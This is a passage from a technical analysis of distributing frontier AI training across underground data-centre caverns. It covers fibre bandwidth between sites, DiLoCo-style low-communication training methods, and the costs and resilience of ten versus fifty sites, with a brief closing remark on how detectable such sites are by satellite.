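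The cables would take up little tunnel space. Each of the 19 caverns would hold about 25,000 accelerators. If each accelerator has a 400 Gb/s connection and the links have Meta's ratio of capacity to traffic, each cavern needs about 3,600 Tb/s of capacity to the others. At one 800 Gb/s signal per pair of fibres, that takes about 4,500 pairs, or around 30 cables of 288 fibres. Sending 64 signals through each pair, each on a different colour of light, would reduce this to about 70 pairs, which fit in one cable.

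Each cavern should have cables in two separate tunnels, so that a fire in one tunnel does not cut the cavern off. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) describes how the largest clusters at OpenAI and Microsoft spread their traffic over many paths and bypass failed links. This lets training continue through many network faults that would previously have interrupted it.

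Equipment for longer distances is also on sale. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system that joins data centres over 83 km of fibre at 136 Tb/s, with a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds. That delay is plausible, since light would take 0.83 milliseconds to travel through the fibre and back.

### What distant sites have to exchange

Distant sites can limit their traffic by using data-parallel training, in which each site has a complete copy of the model. As *Agora* (2026) explains, all the copies start each step with identical parameters. Each site processes its own share of the batch and calculates a gradient, the set of numbers that shows how every parameter should change. The sites then combine their gradients and apply the same update. No site can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so one slow link delays them all.

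The time for an exchange is roughly:

exchange time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth + delay in the fibre

The gradient of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per parameter, is 2 TB, or 16 terabits. The table shows how long it takes to send one way.

| Bandwidth | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 100 Tb/s | 0.16 seconds |
| 10 Tb/s | 1.6 seconds |
| 1 Tb/s | 16 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes |

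At 10 Tb/s, the exchange would add 8% to a 20-second step if the chips waited for all of it. Another 1,000 km of fibre would add only 5 milliseconds, so bandwidth matters much more than distance.

Google has trained models across multiple data centres since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra this way, keeping the data centres synchronised. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with several groups of 8,960 chips, which Epoch AI suspects were in two to four buildings close together. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

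Microsoft is building for longer distances. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and TechInformed reports that the company added 120,000 miles of fibre to its AI network in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". That could mean a single synchronised run, or it could mean different stages of one model's development, since Microsoft says it can distribute pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation across the network.

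The network industry expects more training to be spread across distant sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join clusters in different regions. *ScaleAcross* (2026) notes a difficulty: RoCEv2, a protocol that gives accelerators direct access to one another's memory within a cluster, does not naturally extend over long distances. At 10 Tb/s, about 6 GB of data is in transit along 1,000 km of fibre, so the equipment at each end must handle far more unacknowledged data than it would inside one building.

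*GeoPipe* (2025) describes dedicated high-bandwidth links between sites as impractical because they are expensive and used inefficiently. Its system joined 64 Huawei accelerators in three data centres. The cost objection makes sense at that size, but the fibre would cost very little compared with a gigawatt of computing hardware, which costs about $40 billion.

### A ten-gigawatt run on 23 sites

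Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) contains the most detailed public design, for a 10 GW run spread over 23 data centres in the eastern United States. Each would be near a gas power station with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and a 4,800 km fibre ring would connect them. The 10 GW is total power, or about 7.4 GW of IT power at the assumed PUE of 1.35.

Epoch AI assumes ordinary data-parallel training of a 72-trillion-parameter model, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP over 100 days. Bigger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but Epoch AI estimates that batches beyond about 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of text) teach the model little more. At that size, the run needs about 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each.

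To keep the slowdown below 5%, each exchange must take less than a quarter of a second. Sending the gradient of about 1,150 terabits at 6,000 Tb/s takes 190 milliseconds, and the fibre delay around the ring adds 24. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The bandwidth is 30 times that of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that it would cost $410 million, including $290 million for laying fibre. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, plus another $150 billion for the racks.

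A gigawatt run needs much less bandwidth. With a trillion parameters and 20-second steps, it needs 16 Tb/s to finish each exchange within 5% of the step time. By Epoch AI's figures, a single pair of fibres can carry 51 Tb/s. The trench would be most of the cost, at about $53,000 a kilometre, or $53 million for a 1,000 km ring. A ring also gives every site two routes to the others, so one cut would not isolate any of them.

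Epoch AI still expects developers to build larger single sites before turning to networks, because more sites mean more permits, more links that can fail and more complicated software. A centralised cluster can also run any training method designed for separate sites, while separate sites can't run every method designed for a centralised cluster. Epoch AI expects companies to use single sites for runs of up to about a gigawatt and networks for runs of more than 10 GW, with individual sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

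An underground developer might have to split a run much sooner than Epoch AI's reasoning suggests. That reasoning is mostly about electricity, but a cavern that releases its heat into a river may reach the limit of what the river can absorb before it runs out of power.

### Training with fewer exchanges

An owner without dedicated fibre needs a method that communicates less. The best known is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, introduced by Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*. It works as follows:

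1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, typically 500 in the original experiments, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model. It also carries over some momentum from previous updates.
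6. Every site receives the updated model and the cycle begins again.

The sites need to communicate only to average their updates and share the updated model. With eight groups of chips and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same computation and data. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Perplexity was 2.9% higher when the groups exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50. The largest model tested had only 400 million parameters.

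For a trillion-parameter model with 20-second steps, 500 steps take 2.8 hours. Sending 16 terabits evenly over that time would require only 1.6 Gb/s. The original DiLoCo could not spread out the transfer, because all the sites stopped and exchanged the whole model at once.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues removed that obstacle in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). Their version sends the model one piece at a time while the chips continue training. It also sends only four bits per parameter, which would shrink the 2 TB update to 0.5 TB. In simulations with a 100-billion-parameter model, links of 1 to 5 Gb/s kept the chips busy 95% of the time, whereas ordinary data-parallel training needed about 300 Gb/s. The actual training experiments were smaller, with two groups of chips and models of at most 4 billion parameters.

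The resulting loss of quality depends on the number of sites and the size of the model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) compared ordinary training with DiLoCo, in which groups exchanged updates every 30 steps, on models of up to 10 billion parameters. With eight groups, DiLoCo's prediction error was 3.9% higher for a 35-million-parameter model but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion, two groups did slightly better than ordinary training, while four had a 0.29% higher error.

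Even percentages that small matter, because small improvements in prediction error take a lot of computation. Closing a gap of 0.29% would take about 6% more computation by Charles and colleagues' formula for ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates a much larger penalty from the same study, equivalent to dividing the training computation by 1.5 for eight sites. Extending that rule gives a divisor of about 1.6 for ten sites and 2.1 for fifty. The penalty shrank as the models in the study grew, so it may be lower for a frontier model, but the study did not go beyond eight groups. Douillard, Feng and colleagues tried 64 groups and found no harm, but each added group also brought more data and computation, so their test does not measure the penalty.

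*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that also stops sites from waiting for each other. Each group of chips sends pieces of its model to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived after a short wait and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If a group fails, the others continue, and it catches up when it returns. In Google's simulation of 600,000 chips that each fail once a year, a single group did useful work 69% of the time, compared with 94% for eight groups. In real training runs with eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched those trained the ordinary way.

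*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Chips of different generations can work in the same run, which would help an owner who fills caverns over several years.

Larger models have also been trained over slow connections. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gb/s network with negligible harm to its learning. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *Covenant-72B* on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, using up to 20 contributors at a time. The contributors alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds. The model beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had nearly twice as much training data, on one broad test of knowledge (67.1% to 65.6%) but lost on several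 others.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports the least encouraging result. A small model trained across three supercomputers had a perplexity of 34.7, worse than the 28.2 from the same training at one site.

| Work | Largest model | Groups of chips | Link between them | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 0.4 billion | 8 | 500 times fewer exchanges | slightly better at 150 million parameters |
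| Charles and colleagues (2025) | 10 billion | 4 | exchange every 30 steps | error 0.29% higher |
| DiLoCoX (2025) | 107 billion | – | 1 Gb/s | negligible loss reported |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 | 0.5 Gb/s down, 0.11 Gb/s up | mixed, against similar models |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | 4 regions | 2–5 Gb/s | 64.1% against 64.4% in separate benchmark tests |
| Cross-Facility (2026) | small | 3 | exchange every 1,000 steps | clearly worse |

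All of these runs are far below the frontier. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly an 800th of the estimate for Grok 3. If each of its 20 contributors supplied the minimum of eight chips, their hardware would fill little more than two racks. Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth is unlikely to limit internet training soon and that getting enough people to contribute chips is the harder problem. An owner of ten caverns full of accelerators would not have that problem, but would be relying on a method that these experiments have not tested at frontier scale. With dedicated fibre, the owner could use ordinary data-parallel training instead and avoid that risk and any loss of quality.

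Reinforcement learning is easier to divide. Most chips generate answers to problems while the rest use the scored answers to improve the model. The chips generating answers can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, and they send back mainly text. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning project, more than 800 machines generated answers, using four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. One cavern could do the updating while the others generated answers.

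### Ten sites of 100 MW, or fifty of 20 MW

The table uses the optimistic layout and splits the gigawatt load into sites of either 100 MW or 20 MW. A 100 MW site needs two standard caverns, while a 20 MW site needs one four-storey cavern about 75 m long. Each site has two access tunnels, 1 km long and 50 m² in cross-section.

| | One site of 1 GW | Ten sites of 100 MW | Fifty sites of 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
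| Total power, each site | 1,200–1,400 MW | 120–140 MW | 24–28 MW |
| Suitable grid voltage | 400 kV | 132 kV | 33 kV |
| Cooling water at a 10 °C rise, each site | 24 m³/s | 2.4 m³/s | 0.5 m³/s |
| River flow needed to limit warming to 3 °C, each site | 80 m³/s | 8 m³/s | 1.6 m³/s |
| Computing lost if one site stops | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Rock removed for access tunnels, all sites | 0.1 million m³ | 1 million m³ | 5 million m³ |
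| Total power, all sites | 1,200–1,400 MW | 1,200–1,400 MW | 1,200–1,400 MW |

Spreading the run across many sites makes its heat easier to release, because many ordinary rivers carry the 8 m³/s that a 100 MW site needs, even in a dry summer. The sites would have to be on different rivers or far apart, because ten sites close together on one river would warm it as much as a single large one. A 20 MW site could use dry coolers instead of a river, and these would cover 0.1 to 0.2 hectares, about the size of a warehouse roof.

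Smaller sites would also be easier to connect to the grid. Epoch AI reports that American requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, and both kinds of smaller site would be below that size. The load at a 100 MW site would swing by up to 80 MW instead of 800 MW. If all the sites were on the same grid and trained in step, the swings would still add up to about 800 MW. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites would drift out of step and the swings would partly cancel.

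Spreading the caverns across several sites limits the damage from a fire mostly by giving each site separate access tunnels and substations. A fire that destroys one standard cavern removes about 5% of the computing whether the caverns are all at one site or spread out in pairs. But a blocked tunnel or a burned-out substation could stop an entire gigawatt site, whereas it would stop only a tenth of the computing if the caverns were split among ten sites. The software has to let the other sites continue, as Decoupled DiLoCo and Meta's fault-tolerant method do.

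Digging is the first cost repeated at each site. At DUNE's contract price of $760 per cubic metre, the extra access tunnels would cost about $0.7 billion for ten sites and $3.7 billion for fifty. With fifty sites, crews would have to remove two and a half times as much rock for access as for the caverns. Short tunnels into a hillside, or disused mines, would reduce the digging.

Smaller sites also need more spare equipment in total. A gigawatt site can run on five 340 MVA transformers plus one spare, about 2,040 MVA in total. If each smaller site has two transformers, either of which can carry its full load, the total is 2,800 MVA whether there are ten sites or fifty. Pumps and heat exchangers need duplicates in the same way.

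Spare computing trays are harder to share between sites. Suppose 200 trays fail a day across the whole run, and each site stocks enough for three days plus a margin of two standard deviations in case more fail than expected. One large site would need about 650 spares, ten sites would need about 760 in total, and fifty would need about 950.

Some jobs need people on site at all hours, however small the load. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees. If each site needs at least four people on duty, ten sites need 200 employees and fifty need 1,000, not counting most repair staff. Repair crews could travel between nearby sites, but a fault might then wait hours for a technician.

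Ten sites of 100 MW look much better than fifty of 20 MW. With ten sites, the river and grid connection that each one needs are already a manageable size, and the extra tunnels cost less than 2% as much as the computing hardware. Fifty sites would cost another $3 billion in tunnels and require five times as many guards and operators. An owner trying to hide the run would also have to explain fifty building projects, each still above the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find an unconcealed data centre. Fifty sites would make sense mainly for an owner who already had fifty suitable mines.
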